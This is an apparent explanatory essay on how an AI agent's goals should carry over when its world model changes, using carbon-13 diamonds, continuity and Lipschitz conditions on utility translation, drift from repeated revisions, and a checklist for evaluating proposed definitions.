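More context can help the agent decide whether to count carbon-13 diamonds. If it makes diamonds for wedding rings or to earn money for a company, it can ask whether carbon-13 serves that purpose. If the purpose is to carry heat away from electronics, the answer may depend on the mix of carbon. Diamond conducts heat best when all its atoms are the same kind of carbon, and worst when the two kinds are equally mixed, so a pure carbon-13 diamond would be good and a mixed one worse. An agent's other goals give weaker guidance. An agent that also cares about beauty might accept carbon-13, while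 one that cares about purity might not. The agent or its designer may also have *meta-preferences*, or preferences about how to extend its preferences to new cases.

If the meta-preferences are ambiguous too, *Reward splintering for AI design* suggests accepting several extensions and taking a conservative mix of them. In the AXRP interview, Armstrong gives the example of adding the logarithms of the competing utilities. Suppose the agent has 100 hours, and in each it can make one carbon-12 diamond or three carbon-13 diamonds. If both kinds count, it should make 300 carbon-13 diamonds, and if only carbon-12 counts, 100 carbon-12 diamonds. If it instead maximizes the logarithm of the total number of diamonds plus the logarithm of the number of carbon-12 diamonds, it spends 75 hours on carbon-12 and 25 on carbon-13, which gives 75 diamonds of each kind.

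Daniel Filan, the interviewer, points out that this fails when the extensions are opposed. One extension of a person's goals might always favour a higher bank balance, while another favours a higher balance until the Bitcoin blockchain reaches a certain length and a lower one after that. Past that length, no change in the balance satisfies both. Armstrong would ignore such grue-like reversals unless the person's behaviour gave evidence for one. The mix therefore depends on first deciding which extensions to include.

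#### Continuity does not settle the case

Suppose three models differ only in what a crystal is made of. Its atoms have the diamond arrangement in all three, but they are carbon-12 in one model, carbon-13 in another and silicon in the third. The old goal gives the carbon-12 crystal a utility of 1 and the silicon crystal a utility of 0. Models at distance zero must have the same values, so the distance between models can determine the utility of the carbon-13 crystal.

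| Distance between two models | Model at distance zero from carbon-13 | Utility of the carbon-13 crystal |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in protons per atom | Carbon-12 | 1 |
| 0 if both or neither contain carbon-12, otherwise 1 | Silicon | 0 |
| Difference in protons plus difference in neutrons | None | Any value |

To choose between these distances, the designer must decide whether neutrons matter to the goal, which is the original question. Baigent and Huang (1990) argue similarly in *Topological Social Choice: Reply to Le Breton and Uriarte* that a topology on preferences should reflect the features that matter for the purpose at hand, and that its popularity in another field does not justify using it.

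Filan raises a related difficulty about features new to a model. A longer blockchain makes almost no difference to most people's values, but a feature that records whether everyone is still conscious makes an enormous one. Armstrong replies that human judgement clearly separates the two cases. That is true, but the designer then has to build this judgement into the distance.

A defender of formal definitions can reply that continuity was meant to constrain answers, not to supply them. Logical consistency likewise rules out some combinations of beliefs without showing which of the rest are true. For example, suppose an agent values carbon-13 diamonds only if it estimates that carbon-13 makes up less than 1.1% of all carbon. The true share on Earth is close to 1.1%, so a tiny measurement error could decide whether the agent values them. If the distance between two models is the difference between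 their estimates of this share, continuity excludes this rule but allows the agent to always value carbon-13 diamonds or to never value them.

This reply is convincing, but it limits what a definition of continuity can achieve. A designer who wants the agent to handle carbon-13 correctly has to provide the answer separately or give the agent the wider goals from which to work it out.

### Four strengths of requirement

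| Requirement | What it ensures | What it still allows |
|---|---|---|
| Continuity at the old model | Small enough revisions of the old model have little effect | Jumps between other models |
| Uniform continuity | The same accuracy is enough for every model | The accuracy needed may be very hard to achieve |
| Lipschitz bound | The change in values is at most a fixed multiple of the change in model | Large changes, if the multiple or the change in model is large |
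| Continuity except at rare models | Most small errors have little effect | Large effects near the exceptions |

Requiring continuity only at the old model is a weak condition. It permits a rule that gives the right end of the corridor a utility of 1 up to p = 0.5 and 0 after that. An agent whose estimate of p was close to 0.5 could lose its goal because of a tiny error in that estimate.

Continuity at every model excludes that rule, but values may still change very quickly. Suppose the agent is certain that p is above zero, and the utility of the right end is (1 + cos(1/p))/2. This is continuous at every p above zero, yet near p = 0.0016 it falls from 1 to 0 when p changes by only 0.000008. Closer to zero, it changes even faster. Uniform continuity rules this out. The two requirements differ here only because the family of models leaves out p = 0. If p can take any value from 0 to 1, including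 both ends, continuity at every model implies uniform continuity.

With a Lipschitz bound, the designer can calculate how accurate the model needs to be. Under the linear rule, whose multiple is 0.5, the agent must know p to within 0.1 to keep utilities within 0.05. Under the square-root rule, which has no such bound in p, it must know p to within 0.0025 near p = 0. But the bound applies the same multiple to every change, so the distance has to count the loss of consciousness as a far larger change than a longer blockchain.

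Allowing exceptions at rare models would accommodate phase changes, but "rare" is hard to define. In the two-room example, matching the rooms as well as possible with the old model causes jumps at only two points on the circle, t = π/2 and t = 3π/2. If every t is equally likely, the chance of landing exactly on either point is zero. In practice, though, a jump matters if an error could carry the agent across it. If the agent knows t to within 0.01, about 0.6% of models are close enough to a jump for this to happen. If it knows t only to within 0.1, about 6% are.

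Rare jumps can also be unavoidable. An agent whose model changes gradually from t = 0 to t = π must cross one of the two points, however unlikely they seemed in advance. The agent could consult people when it approaches a jump, but this precaution is available only while people can still provide guidance. *Reward splintering for AI design* proposes that an AI check in with people at first when it extends its preferences, but continue by itself once they can no longer guide it.

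#### Larger errors

Continuity puts no limit on the effect of a large error. *Quantitative robustness of instance ranking problems* describes a separate measure, the *breakdown point*, the largest share of the data that can be wrong before an estimate becomes unreasonable. One extreme value can make an average unreasonable, for instance, while a median can tolerate errors in almost half the data.

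A designer could similarly ask how large p must be before the extra cell becomes as good as the right end. If all the utility that the right end loses goes to the extra cell, this happens only at p = 1 under the linear rule, at p = 0.25 under the square-root rule, and as soon as p exceeds zero under the jump rule. The linear and square-root rules are both continuous, but the linear rule tolerates a much larger error.

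### Small changes add up

Suppose an agent gives one outcome a utility of 1 and another a utility of 0. Each time it revises its model, it lowers the first utility by 0.01 and raises the second by 0.01. After 51 revisions it prefers the second outcome, and after 100 the two utilities are reversed. If each revision changes the model by a distance of 0.01, every step satisfies a Lipschitz bound with constant 1.

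If the errors are independent and equally likely to go in either direction, their typical total grows only with the square root of the number of changes. It is 0.1 after 100 changes and reaches 1 after about 10,000. A consistent bias is therefore more dangerous than noise of the same size.

Suppose instead that each model has one fixed utility function. A Lipschitz bound then limits the total change in values to a multiple of the distance between the first and last models, however many steps the agent takes. If the agent returns to its original model, it also regains its original values. An agent that translates its current values at each step has no such guarantee, as the path around the two-room circle showed.

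Translating directly from the original model can also reveal ambiguities that step-by-step translation hides. Suppose an agent learns to count red objects in a place where the red objects are exactly the cubes. Its first model records only colour, so when it moves to a place with objects of other shapes, it keeps counting the red ones. If it later adds shape to its model, its current goal clearly concerns colour, but its original examples fit "count the cubes" equally well. Armstrong therefore recommends using the model of the training environment, rather than later translations, to look for such ambiguities.

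A designer could also limit the total change from the original utilities, for example to 0.2. That would prevent a reversal, but it might also exclude desirable changes. Armstrong's example is the statement that "all men are created equal". The men who wrote it did not intend votes for women, yet Armstrong considers women's suffrage a successful extension of the idea. A limit on each step would allow this change but also a harmful one of the same size, so a designer couldn't use it to distinguish moral progress from drift.

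### A checklist for a proposed definition

1. Find the models at distance zero from each other, and check that the agent should have the same values in all of them. The sealed room with and without a person is a good test.
2. Look for isolated models. Continuity has no effect there, so the designer needs a numerical limit on how much values can change.
3. Try some bad translations, such as one that swaps the ends of the corridor or makes the agent indifferent. If they pass, the definition needs a further condition.
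4. Describe the models in different basic terms, and see whether the same translations are still continuous.
5. Check that the definition lets the agent change its plans when it learns a fact, as with the patient's allergy.
6. Work out how accurate the agent's model must be, and how likely an error of realistic size is to carry the agent across a jump.
7. Calculate how far values could move after 100 revisions, including revisions that lead back to the original model.
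8. For cases like carbon-13, write down which assumption supplies the answer, and check that the choice of distance has not supplied it unnoticed.
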